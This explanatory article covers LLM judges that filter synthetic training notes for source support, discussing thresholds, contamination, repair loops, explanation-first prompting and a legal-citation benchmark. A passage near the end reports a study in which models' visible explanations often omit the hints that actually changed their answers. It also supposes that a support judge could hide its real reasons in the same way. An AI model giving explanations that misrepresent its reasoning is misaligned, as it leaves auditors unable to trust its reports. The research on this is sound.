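The false rejection rates for Jev and GPT-6 Astra are calculated from the paper's counts, and the last column is calculated with the contamination formula. In both comparisons, the decision model accepts more supported notes and more unsupported ones. The threshold may explain part of this difference, since Hobbs and Hinson counted any probability of at least 0.5 as "supported", and a higher threshold would make a decision model stricter. At these settings, the general-purpose models suit a pipeline that can easily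 write more notes, while the decision models suit one that has few documents and can tolerate some errors.

Larger models have an advantage on notes that require reasoning. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that Jev came within three points of GPT-6 on general judging tasks where the judge could read the verdict directly from the text. It fell behind where the judge had to work the verdict out, as in maths and logic. A cheap checker should therefore be tested on notes that add up figures or combine distant sentences before it is used to filter them.

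### A prompt and a note that goes through it

*Play Favorites* (2025) includes a complete prompt for judging faithfulness. In paraphrase, it has these parts:

1. Here are a task, with its context, and a candidate answer. Decide whether the answer is faithful to the task and context.
2. Count the answer as unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context, or if the task requires an answer based on the context, as a summary does.
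3. If the task has no such requirement, the answer may use the model's own knowledge, even where nobody can verify it.
4. Explain your reasoning, then choose one verdict: none, some, about half, most or all of the answer is faithful.

Suppose the judge receives the Eiffel Tower passage and note from the previous section. A careful judge would accept the completion date and the inference that the tower was temporary, but not the claims about the Champ de Mars and the height of 200 metres. The passage supports two of the four claims, so the verdict is "about half". A support filter should pass only notes with the verdict "all", so the program rejects this one.

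If the writing model had got the height right, three claims would hold and the verdict would be "most", but the program would still reject the note. However, if the task field contained "Write a note about the Eiffel Tower" instead of "Summarise this passage", the third part of the prompt could allow the Champ de Mars, and the note would then pass.

The exemption makes sense in a prompt that covers many kinds of task, but a support filter should leave it out. Do Rosario and Atef give a better instruction, which requires the judge to use only the evidence and to mark a claim unsupported if any important part of it is missing, contradicted, exaggerated or broader than the evidence.

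CuratorKIT's judge checks whether a note is factually accurate, grounded in the source, free of contradiction, and free of "parametric drift", which means relying on what the model learned in training instead of on the passage. If its grounding score matched the share of supported claims, the corrected Eiffel Tower note would score 0.75. It would pass at the default threshold of 0.7 and fail at the companion study's threshold of 0.8. In both cases, the judge would list the Champ de Mars as an unsupported claim. A builder who wants the strict meaning of "supported" can ignore the score and reject every note for which the judge lists an unsupported claim.

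Two of CuratorKIT's defaults also affect the results. According to the *CuratorKIT* release page, the writing model judges its own notes unless the user names another judge. The library also rejects a note if the judge fails to answer in the required format, as small judges often do. Those rejections aren't evidence of whether the source supports the note, so they need to be counted separately.

### What the score means

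A yes-or-no verdict shows clearly which notes pass, but the builder can adjust the filter only by rewriting the prompt. With a graded score, the builder can adjust the threshold instead, if they know what the score measures.

In *HalluScan* (2026), the score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. A longer note can therefore contain more unsupported claims and get the same score. With one unsupported claim, a note with four claims scores 0.75 and a note with twenty scores 0.95. The *HalluScan* judge may also use general knowledge, which a support filter has to rule out. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a service that also returns a score from 0 to 1 but treats a partly supported claim as not grounded.

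A probability measures something else, namely how strongly the model favours one verdict over the other. Decision models return it directly. With some text-writing models, a program can calculate it from the probabilities of the possible answer tokens:

score = P("supported") ÷ (P("supported") + P("unsupported"))

If the model gives "supported" a probability of 0.6 and "unsupported" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Not every provider releases these probabilities, and Do Rosario and Atef could not get them for GPT-6 Astra. They refused to substitute a confidence that the model states in words, because it estimates a different quantity. The same caution applies to CuratorKIT's score, which the judge writes as part of its answer, so a score of 0.7 does not mean the note has a 70% chance of being supported.

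The same threshold can be strict on one scale and lenient on another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tried two published scoring methods on FaithDial, both with a threshold of 0.5. With the 35B judge, G-Eval, which gives an overall score, kept 94% of the faithful replies, but only 33% of the replies it kept were faithful. CheckEval, which uses a checklist, kept 65% of the faithful replies, and 70% of the replies it kept were faithful. Its F1 was 0.672, compared with 0.614 for the team's own filter, and it also outperformed that filter with the smaller judges. A checklist is therefore worth trying before a single overall score.

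### Where to put the threshold

The table uses the invented judge from the first section, with 8,000 supported notes and 2,000 unsupported ones. The row for 0.7 repeats the judge's original error rates, and the other rows show what might happen at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Supported notes kept | Unsupported notes kept | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
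| 0.5 | 7,840 | 900 | 2% | 45% | 10.3% |
| 0.6 | 7,760 | 600 | 3% | 30% | 7.2% |
| 0.7 | 7,600 | 400 | 5% | 20% | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | 7,040 | 220 | 12% | 11% | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | 5,600 | 80 | 30% | 4% | 1.4% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 removes 180 unsupported notes and 560 supported ones, or about three supported notes for each unsupported one. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 removes about ten supported notes for each unsupported one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a replacement. Fatehi and colleagues spent roughly 10 cents per record, so ten replacements would cost about a dollar, which is cheap if an error could harm a patient. The higher threshold is less worthwhile if the documents are scarce, or if most of the lost notes are sound inferences that the dataset needs.

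A builder needs labelled notes to draw up such a table, because the error rates of a default threshold from someone else's pipeline are unknown. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, report no comparison of their two thresholds.

A threshold should be tested on different labelled notes from those used to choose it. Do Rosario and Atef measured the difference this makes in a system that sends some of Jev's claims to GPT-6 Astra. Balanced accuracy was 75.8% when they chose the system's threshold on the same claims they scored, and 74.1% when they chose it on separate claims.

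*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a way to choose a threshold with a guarantee. The user sets a maximum error rate and a confidence level, and the judge gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is low enough to meet them. For a support filter, the error rate to limit is contamination, the share of passing notes that are unsupported. A simple version is to fix the threshold and then read a fresh random sample of the notes that pass. If all 149 notes in a sample are supported, contamination is below 2% with 95% confidence, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. If one is unsupported, the sample has to grow to 236 notes with no further errors to reach the same bound.

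Uncertain notes can also go to a second judge. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a stronger judge, using a threshold they fixed in advance. On 1,610 held-out pairs of answers, this method was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. In support checking, however, Do Rosario and Atef's combined system had a false acceptance rate of 19.2%, against 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra alone, but it cost a third as much and had about the same balanced accuracy. Sending claims to GPT-6 Astra at random worked equally well, so Jev's confidence was little help in identifying its mistakes.

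A filter can keep out more unsupported notes by sending only the notes that the cheap judge accepts to the second judge. A note then passes only if both judges accept it, so the false acceptance rate cannot exceed that of the stricter judge. This also causes more false rejections.

### Planted errors and a second filter for quality

CuratorKIT can run a quality filter alongside the support filter. To test both filters, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters write question-answer pairs from 1,500 passages of contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. About a fifth of the pairs had one of four planted faults. For pairs written with the two larger models, the filtering stage caught 82% to 90% of answers that contradicted the passage and 82% to 88% of answers that did not fit the passage's subject area. It caught only 28% to 42% of the faults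 in the question or instruction.

The fault closest to the Champ de Mars claim is an answer that relies on the model's own knowledge. The filters caught 77% to 78% of these answers from the 8B writer but only 48% to 50% from the 4B writer, and a larger judge barely helped.

The results for the 1.7B writer are hard to interpret. With the 14B judge, the filters caught 17% to 27% of its planted faults, depending on the type, while the support filter rejected 20% of all its pairs. Planted faults were hardly more likely to be rejected than its pairs overall. Perhaps such a small model often failed to write the intended fault, in which case the labels are wrong.

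Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the two filters catch largely different failures and that a pipeline needs both. Their evidence is the Jaccard overlap (the number of pairs both filters rejected divided by the number at least one rejected), which was 0.28 to 0.32 with the 35B judge. However, the overlap is low mainly because the quality filter rejected so many pairs. For the 1.7B writer, the quality filter rejected 50.7% of the pairs and the support filter 25.7%, and 18.4% failed both. So 72% of the pairs that failed the support filter also failed the quality filter, compared with about 51% if the two filters were unrelated. With the 14B judge, about half of the pairs that failed the support filter also failed the quality filter.

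The support filter is still necessary, because 6.5% to 8.5% of all pairs failed it and passed the quality filter. But adding the quality filter is wasteful for someone who cares only about support, because it discards about a third or more of all pairs that the support filter would keep.

### Discarding, retrying or repairing

The simplest option is to discard a rejected note, which gives the judge only one chance to make a mistake. But passages that the writing model handles poorly may then end up with no notes. A pipeline can instead run the same prompt again, or try to diagnose the failure and change something before retrying.

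CuratorKIT uses the support score to diagnose why an answer failed. In the study, a score of 0.5 or more counted as a near miss, so the program first generated new answers at three temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). A lower score suggested that the model had ignored the passage, so the program first tried a stricter prompt that confined the model to the passage. If these attempts failed, the program rewrote the question. When an answer failed the quality filter, the program rewrote it once, based on the judge's criticism.

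Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared this repair process with plain retry, which ran the original prompt up to five more times. Both methods used the 14B judge.

| Writer | Accepted with no second attempt | Accepted with plain retry | Accepted with diagnosed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 74% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 72% | 89% |

Diagnosed repair saved more pairs, especially with the larger writers, but many of them had failed on quality rather than support. For the 8B writer, 1,555 of the 2,465 recovered pairs had already passed the support filter. The program rewrote them and then repeated only the quality check. The rewriting step is meant to leave the facts alone, but nothing verifies this, and these rewrites make up 22% of the accepted pairs. A pipeline that rewrites notes should run the support check last.

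The study also reports that repair caught 89.3% of the planted faults from the 8B writer, compared with 48.7% for plain retry. These figures can't be measures of the same thing, because planted faults made up about 20% of the pairs. Rejecting 89.3% of them would mean rejecting about 18% of all pairs, but only 11.5% were still rejected after repair. The repair figure is consistent with rejections counted before any repair, and the retry figure with rejections counted at the end, so the comparison doesn't show which method leaves fewer bad pairs in the dataset.

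Every new attempt is also another chance for the judge to accept an unsupported note. Suppose the invented judge, with its threshold at 0.7, has rejected 2,000 of 10,000 notes. These notes come from difficult passages, and 60% of the writing model's new attempts at them are unsupported. The judge passes 95% of supported notes and 20% of unsupported ones, so each attempt passes with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.50, and 24% of those that pass are unsupported. After up to four attempts per note, 1,875 more notes pass, and 450 of them are unsupported. The share of unsupported notes in the whole dataset rises from 5.0% to 8.6%.

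If the new attempts had the usual base rate of 20%, contamination would stay at 5%. Repair is therefore safe only as far as it makes the writing model more accurate, and a high recovery rate does not show that it has. The dataset should mark repaired notes so that someone can check a sample of them separately.

### Training a model on the filtered notes

Finally, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen3 model on each version of the data and tested it on 1,400 instructions. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer.

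| Writer of the training data | Unfiltered | Support filter only | Both filters | Both filters with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.523 | 0.537 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.558 | 0.554 | 0.561 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.573 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.559 |

Using a larger writer helped much more than filtering did. Filtering raised the score by 0.016 at most, and the support filter alone slightly lowered it for the 4B writer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that differences this small may be noise.

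The study measures faithfulness by the similarity between the trained model's answer and the source passage, which is also a poor test of support. The similarity score stayed between 0.853 and 0.868 in every condition. An answer that gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 200 metres is almost as similar to the passage as one that gives 300, so the score could easily miss the errors that a support filter is meant to remove. All the writers, judges and trained models came from the Qwen family, and the comparison of exact and retrieved passages used only FaithDial. The small gains therefore don't establish whether filtering makes a trained model more faithful to its sources.

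## Asking for an explanation before the score

The *Play Favorites* prompt in the previous section has the judge explain its reasoning before choosing a verdict. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the prompt and the tokens before it. The explanation can therefore affect the score only if it comes first; otherwise, it can only justify a score the model has already given.

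In this invented example, a judge checks the claim that the Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars. The source passage says only that the tower is in Paris.

| Format | Instruction at the end of the prompt | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | Answer "supported" or "unsupported" and nothing else | Supported. |
| Score, then explanation | Give a verdict, then explain it | Supported. The passage describes the Eiffel Tower in Paris, which stands on the Champ de Mars. |
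| Explanation, then score | Compare the claim with the passage, then give a verdict | The passage places the tower in Paris but does not mention the Champ de Mars. Unsupported. |
| Quotation, then score | Copy the words that support the claim, or write "none", then give a verdict | None. Unsupported. |

A judge could reach either verdict in any of these formats, but the last two require it to look for the evidence first. Some newer models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, so their "score only" answers may still follow an explanation.

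If x is the prompt, r an explanation and s a score, the probability of a score under explanation-before-score prompting is

P(s | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(s | x, r)

where the sum runs over all the explanations the judge might write. The format therefore helps only if the judge tends to write good explanations. It should help most when the verdict takes several steps, such as adding up figures, because the judge can write down the intermediate results. A claim that repeats the passage word for word leaves little to work out.

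Explanations could make a judge more accurate or more consistent, and they leave a record that a person can check. The evidence for these three benefits differs.

### Accuracy in the 2023 comparisons

In G-Eval, one of the scoring methods that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, the judge outputs only scores, with no explanation first. The method can easily be mistaken for explanation-before-score prompting because *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes it as using "chain-of-thoughts", a term that usually means step-by-step reasoning about the case at hand. Here the term refers to a general list of evaluation steps, such as reading the article and comparing the summary with it. A model writes this list from the scoring criteria, and the list is added to the judge's prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, removing the list lowered the correlation with human ratings of consistency from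 0.507 to 0.493, a small difference that reflects the value of more detailed instructions.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared the formats. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rate news summaries from SummEval and chat replies from Topical-Chat, then measured how well its ratings correlated with human ratings. Two of the qualities they tested are close to support: whether a summary is consistent with its article, and whether a reply is grounded in the knowledge supplied with it.

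| What the prompt asked for | Correlation for consistency | Correlation for groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, with G-Eval's list of steps | 0.370 | 0.311 |
| Score only | 0.328 | 0.358 |
| Free answer to a question about the quality | 0.476 | 0.563 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.473 | 0.580 |
| Explanation, then score | 0.537 | 0.725 |

Asking for an explanation after the score raised both correlations well above those from asking for the score alone, although the score could not depend on the explanation. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its rating picks one that is easier to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones. But the free answers did about as well, and most of them contained only a number, so much of the improvement probably comes from how the prompt asks for the score.

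The last two rows give the fairest test of explaining first, and it does better there. But Chiang and Lee found neither order significantly better across all the qualities they tested, and for the relevance of summaries, explaining first did worse (0.444 against 0.509). Kendall's tau, which compares rankings, shows almost no difference for consistency (0.337 against 0.340). For the chat replies, the published tau values are identical in both formats for all four qualities, which looks like a copying error. Every rating was an average over 20 outputs, so a filter that asks the judge once may do worse.

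Luo and colleagues tested support more directly by asking ChatGPT for yes-or-no verdicts on summaries. They used one prompt to request the answer alone and another to request step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Test set | Answer only | Explanation first | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 63.3% | 74.3% | +11.0 |
| SummEval | 76.5% | 83.3% | +6.8 |
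| FactCC | 74.7% | 79.5% | +4.8 |
| Polytope | 56.9% | 61.4% | +4.5 |
| FRANK | 80.9% | 82.6% | +1.7 |
| XSumFaith | 64.7% | 63.1% | −1.6 |

The average gain is 4.5 points, but its cause is uncertain. ChatGPT often gave its conclusion first even when told to explain first, and the right-hand column includes those answers. Luo and colleagues also counted replies such as "mostly consistent" as inconsistent. Explanations leave more room for such hedges than one-word answers do, so asking for them may have made the judge stricter without improving its reasoning.

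Even with explanations, ChatGPT was lenient. It accepted more than 95% of the consistent summaries in five of the six test sets. Its balanced accuracy on CoGenSumm was 74.3%, which implies that it also accepted at least 46% of the inconsistent summaries there.

### Newer models on source support

The VeriGray test of Ding and colleagues allows a rough comparison with models that reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. R1 accepted less than half as many unfaithful sentences as V3 and had much higher balanced accuracy. The two models also differ in their later training, so the written reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Reasoning alone doesn't make a judge strict, since the reasoning model QwQ 32B still accepted about half of the unfaithful sentences.

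The decision model Jev writes no text, yet it nearly matched GPT-6 Astra (at low reasoning effort) in do Rosario and Atef's test, which is evidence against needing a written explanation before the score. However, Jev was weak on maths and logic in the tests by Li and colleagues. That fits the idea that explanations help by letting the judge work in steps, because written steps should help more with sums and chains of inference than with a claim the judge can look up in one sentence.

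None of these comparisons changes only the explanation. A builder can test its effect by giving one judge the same labelled notes in two formats, score only and explanation first, and counting the verdicts that change. Suppose there are 200 unsupported notes and the score-only judge accepts 60 of them. With an explanation first, it rejects 22 of those 60 but accepts 6 that it had rejected before. It now accepts 44, so its false acceptance rate falls from 30% to 22%. If the format made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would occur about 0.4% of the time. Repeating the count on supported notes would help show whether the judge has simply become stricter.

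### Consistency

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured whether judges contradict themselves. Thirteen models compared pairs of answers to 650 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. The inconsistency rate is the share of pairs where a judge's preference between the two answers changed with the order. On the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. On the hard set, one model wrote all six answers to a question, so they were closer in quality.

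The judges normally wrote an explanation before giving a verdict. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that asked only for the verdict. These are the inconsistency rates for five of the models.

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
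| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

Without explanations, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six more consistent, though three of those six barely changed. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation and some of the best don't, but not all the results fit. GPT-4o mini, one of the weaker judges, did better without explanations, while the small Qwen3-4B hardly changed and the larger Qwen3-30B got much worse.

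The judges in this test chose the more helpful answer rather than checking support. A support judge can also be consistent but inaccurate, for example by accepting every note. Still, a judge whose verdict depends on irrelevant features of the prompt is a poor basis for a filter. Feng and colleagues also had a judge write a set of criteria once for each question and use it for every pair of answers, which cut inconsistency by 16.1%. For a support filter, a fixed rule with worked examples might reduce inconsistency too, and it takes less compute than writing a new explanation for each note.

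### Is "no explanation" a clean comparison?

A model may still reason when told not to explain. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off or minimised the reasoning mode of six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and looked for reasoning in the visible text. They also tried adding a strict instruction to answer without reasoning.

| Type of question | Visible reasoning, reasoning mode off or minimal | Visible reasoning, with strict instruction added |
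|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

A yes-or-no support check with a strict instruction therefore probably gives a fairly clean comparison, at least in the visible text, but claims with arithmetic need more care. When Lei and colleagues turned numerical multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no checks of a proposed answer, Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly in 37% of its replies even with reasoning mode off. They did not test scores from 1 to 5.

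In the consistency test, the judges chose between answer A, answer B and a tie. This resembles multiple choice, so some "verdict only" replies may have included reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason before their visible answer, so the test removed only the explanation that follows this hidden reasoning. For such models, it may understate what reasoning contributes.

Forcing the format with a template can itself lower accuracy. For four of the models, Lei and colleagues started the reply with a template that the model had to complete with its answer. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions was about 75%, compared with 84% under the strict instruction. The strict instruction had already removed nearly all visible reasoning, so the template probably caused the drop. A builder comparing formats should use a plain instruction and count the replies that contain anything besides the verdict.

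### Explanations that defend a first impression

An explanation can come before the verdict and still serve a conclusion that the model was already likely to reach. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They first recorded the probability that a model gave each option without reasoning, and treated this as its initial belief. They measured the strength of the belief with entropy, scaled to run from 0 (certain) to 1 (all options equally likely):

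entropy = −Σ P(option) × log P(option) ÷ log(number of options)

A support judge that gives "supported" a probability of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.29, while one that gives each verdict 0.5 has an entropy of 1.

The models then reasoned before answering. Wan and colleagues looked most closely at Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When its initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning that said more about the option it favoured and gave fewer reasons to reject the others, and it more often kept its original answer. When it had been confidently wrong, its errors came mainly from the reasoning itself and less often from failing to follow it.

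This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because a confident answer is often right, and then the reasoning should confirm it. A model may also stay wrong because it lacks the knowledge to correct itself. A model checking a note is given the source document, so the closest test is one where Wan and colleagues supplied the facts needed for each question. With those facts, reasoning improved Mistral-7B's accuracy by 7.4 points and Llama3-8B's by 5.7, about twice the gains without them. OLMo2-7B gained slightly less with the facts (2.6 points) than without them (3.5).

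The main risk for a support filter is that the judge accepts a claim because it seems true, even if the source doesn't support it. For example, a judge that associates the Eiffel Tower with the Champ de Mars may start from "supported" and then justify that with the passage's mention of Paris. Asking the judge what the passage fails to establish before it gives a verdict might help. This could also make the judge reject more supported notes, so the builder would have to test it on those too.

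### Scores pushed to the ends of the scale

An explanation can also spoil a graded score. Suppose that a judge's explanation notices the error in a note 70% of the time. After such an explanation, the judge gives "supported" a probability of 0.02. In the other 30% of cases the explanation misses the error, and the probability is 0.97. The formula at the start of this section then gives an overall probability of

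0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.97 = 0.305

A single run gives 0.02 or 0.97, never this figure, depending on which explanation the judge writes, so almost any threshold gives the same result. Averaging the scores from several runs recovers the uncertainty, but the compute needed rises with the number of runs. A builder who adds an explanation will also need to reset any threshold chosen for score-only probabilities.

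*Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) gives an example of scores clustering at one end of the scale. GPT-4 gave its reasons before its scores, and it rated all 100 of one system's summaries 5 out of 5 for consistency. No threshold on those scores could separate the good summaries from the bad ones. The explanations may not be the cause, since GPT-4 generally gave higher scores than ChatGPT, which also gave its reasons first.

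Liu and colleagues found that when a judge is asked for a score alone, a single number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominates the output. They therefore weight each possible score by its probability and add up the results. If a judge gives 3 a probability of 0.6 and 4 a probability of 0.4, the final score is 3.4. If the judge wrote an explanation first, the same calculation would reflect only that one explanation.

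### Quoting the passage before the verdict

A judge that has to quote its evidence can't rely on a vague impression of the passage. This might catch errors like one that Luo and colleagues describe. An article says that people on welfare payments "made up half of" a rental company's income, and the summary leaves out "half of". ChatGPT accepted the summary when it saw it alone, but when it had to choose between that summary and a correct one, it chose the correct one and pointed out the missing proportion. Quoting the article just before the verdict would also put the two wordings close together. The benefit may be smaller, though, because a quotation doesn't reveal that the wordings differ, as a choice between two summaries does.

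The main practical advantage of asking for a quotation is that a program can check whether it is real by searching for it in the source passage, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. If the judge labels the note "supported" but the quoted words are not in the passage, the program rejects the note or asks the judge again. These cases need a separate count, as do answers in the wrong format.

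In *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this kind of check to build training data for judges that give a rating, an explanation and quotations, discarding generated examples whose quotations did not appear word for word in the source. People then reviewed the output of these judges and of several general-purpose models on 50 summaries of customer-service conversations. Most models' ratings and explanations were accurate, but the general-purpose models often failed to cite the right evidence. The REC judges appear to give the rating first, so the results don't show whether quoting evidence before the rating makes the rating more accurate.

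A judge can quote the source accurately and still pass a false claim. For example, it could copy "the drug halves headaches" from the sentence "No trial has shown that the drug halves headaches". Requiring whole sentences prevents this mistake. The format also has to allow more than one quotation, because some supported claims rest on two distant sentences. It also has to allow the answer "none" when nothing supports the claim, or the judge may copy the nearest sentence on the same subject.

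### Training a judge on explanations

Explanations can also be used as training data. In the self-taught approach, a model writes an explanation and a verdict for notes with known labels. Developers keep the explanations that ended in the correct verdict and train the model on them. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* applies this idea to summaries in several languages and uses only generated training examples, which avoids the cost of human labels.

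A judge can給 a bad explanation and still reach the right verdict, which is the method's weak point. A judge that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time, so half of its worthless explanations would enter the training data. Checking quotations would remove some of them.

Hsu and colleagues trained models with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters on about 140,000 examples, some of them written by a model based on Llama 3.1 70B. That model agreed with human labellers 86% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another, but a judge trained on its output can also learn its mistakes.

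Training a judge to reason does not always help. Feng and colleagues tested two JudgeLRM models, which their developers had trained to reason about verdicts using reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs). The 7B version was inconsistent on 64% of the hard pairs, compared with 82% for the model it started from. The 3B version was inconsistent on 76%, up from 69% for its starting model.

### A record that a person can check

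An explanation can reveal that a judge is applying the wrong rule, even when it doesn't improve the verdict. In one case from Luo and colleagues, ChatGPT gave a summary 1 out of 10 for consistency, although three experts had given it full marks. ChatGPT's stated reason was that the summary left out details of the article, but the prompt had asked only whether the article supported what the summary contained. ChatGPT wrote this explanation after the score, so it may not be the true cause, but the builder can use it to decide which part of the prompt to test.

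For this purpose the order matters less, and explaining after the score has a small practical advantage because the program can stop the judge after the score on most notes and have it write full explanations only for a sample.

However, an explanation is not a reliable account of what produced the verdict. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints added, such as an answer the user appeared to favour. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found such mentions in about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning but only 28.6% of the visible answers.

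These were exam-style questions, but a support judge could leave out its real reasons in the same way. It might accept a note because the wording resembles the passage, then write an explanation that discusses the facts instead. If the provider releases the hidden reasoning, saving it gives an auditor more information than the visible explanation does.

An auditor can check whether the explanation is correct about the passage. For an accepted note, this means finding the quoted sentence and deciding whether it supports the whole claim. The auditor should decide before reading the judge's argument, because a persuasive explanation can sway people too.

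## How often judges accept unsupported notes

Published false acceptance rates range from about 3% to 79%, depending on the judge, the texts and the kind of error. PARCEL, a benchmark of court decisions, is the best place to start because it tests seven models on the same claims and reports the results by error type.

### Seven judges on New York court decisions

American lawyers often follow a case citation with a short description in parentheses, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested whether models can tell if a decision supports such a description. They had a model write up to ten supported claims about each of 85 decisions that the New York Court of Appeals issued in 2024 and 2025, for a total of 849. They then had these claims distorted to produce about 1,700 that the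 decisions contradict and about 850 that the decisions don't address.

PARCEL has 3,396 claims. Each judge read the full decision and one claim at a time, and answered "supported", "refuted" or "not found". The prompt was minimal and included no examples.

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Contradicted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted | All unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
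| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 99% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 99% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 3.0% | 12.6% | 6.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 9.1% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 4.4% | 48.8% | 19.2% |

Pooled together, the seven judges accepted 15.4% of absent claims and 4.3% of contradicted ones. This is probably because a judge can reject a contradicted claim as soon as it finds the conflicting sentence, but must check the whole decision for support before rejecting an absent one. The gap varied greatly between models. Llama accepted absent claims eleven times as often as contradicted ones, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted both at nearly the same rate.

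The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of errors. PARCEL has two claims that the source contradicts for every one that is absent from it, which gives an overall rate of about 8%. If four in five of a pipeline's unsupported claims were absent from the source, the same judges would accept about 13% of them.

In the running example, 2,000 of 10,000 notes are unsupported. Suppose each note makes one claim and all the unsupported claims are absent from the source.

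| Judge | Unsupported notes kept | Supported notes kept | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 8,000 | 0.9% |
| All seven pooled | 308 | 7,824 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 975 | 7,120 | 12.0% |

If all 2,000 unsupported notes contradicted their sources instead, 86 of them would remain in the dataset at the pooled rates, and contamination would be 1.1%.

The low figure for Gemini 3 Flash may partly reflect its role in building the dataset. Demir and Canbaz used it to extract real descriptions from lawyers' briefs as examples, and they name no other model in their account of the process. If it also wrote the test claims, it may have found them unusually easy to judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than most of the other judges, so any such advantage does not extend to every Gemini model.

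The labels are also uncertain. Each claim's label came from the instruction given to the model that wrote it, such as to add a detail that the decision omits. If the model added a detail that the decision does contain, the label is wrong, and a judge that correctly accepts the claim is scored as making an error. The only human check of the labels that Demir and Canbaz describe is a reading of the 27 claims that at least six judges got wrong. If 2% of the "absent" claims were actually supported, a perfect judge would accept 2% of them, more than half of Gemini 3 Flash's rate.

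*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each generation condition before computing any results. For PARCEL's seven kinds of distortion and its supported claims, that would mean reading only 120 to 160 claims.

### The kinds of error that pass

Demir and Canbaz also report the share of claims that each judge labelled correctly for each kind of distortion.

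| Distortion | What the false claim does | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed condition | Turns "admissible if" into "admissible regardless of" | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Reversed outcome | Turns "affirmed" into "reversed" | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| Swapped name | Replaces a person or statute with another from the same decision | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Swapped opinion | Credits the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse | 77% | 88% | 98% |
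| Missing detail | Adds a plausible fact, such as the length of a sentence | 45% | 90% | 97% |
| Unaddressed argument | Has the court decline to consider an argument that never came up | 66% | 84% | 93% |
| Invented citation | Brings in a relevant precedent that the decision never cites | 24% | 80% | 95% |

The shares of wrong labels are upper limits on false acceptance. If a judge labels a claim "refuted" when the source doesn't mention it, the label is wrong, but a filter would still discard the claim.

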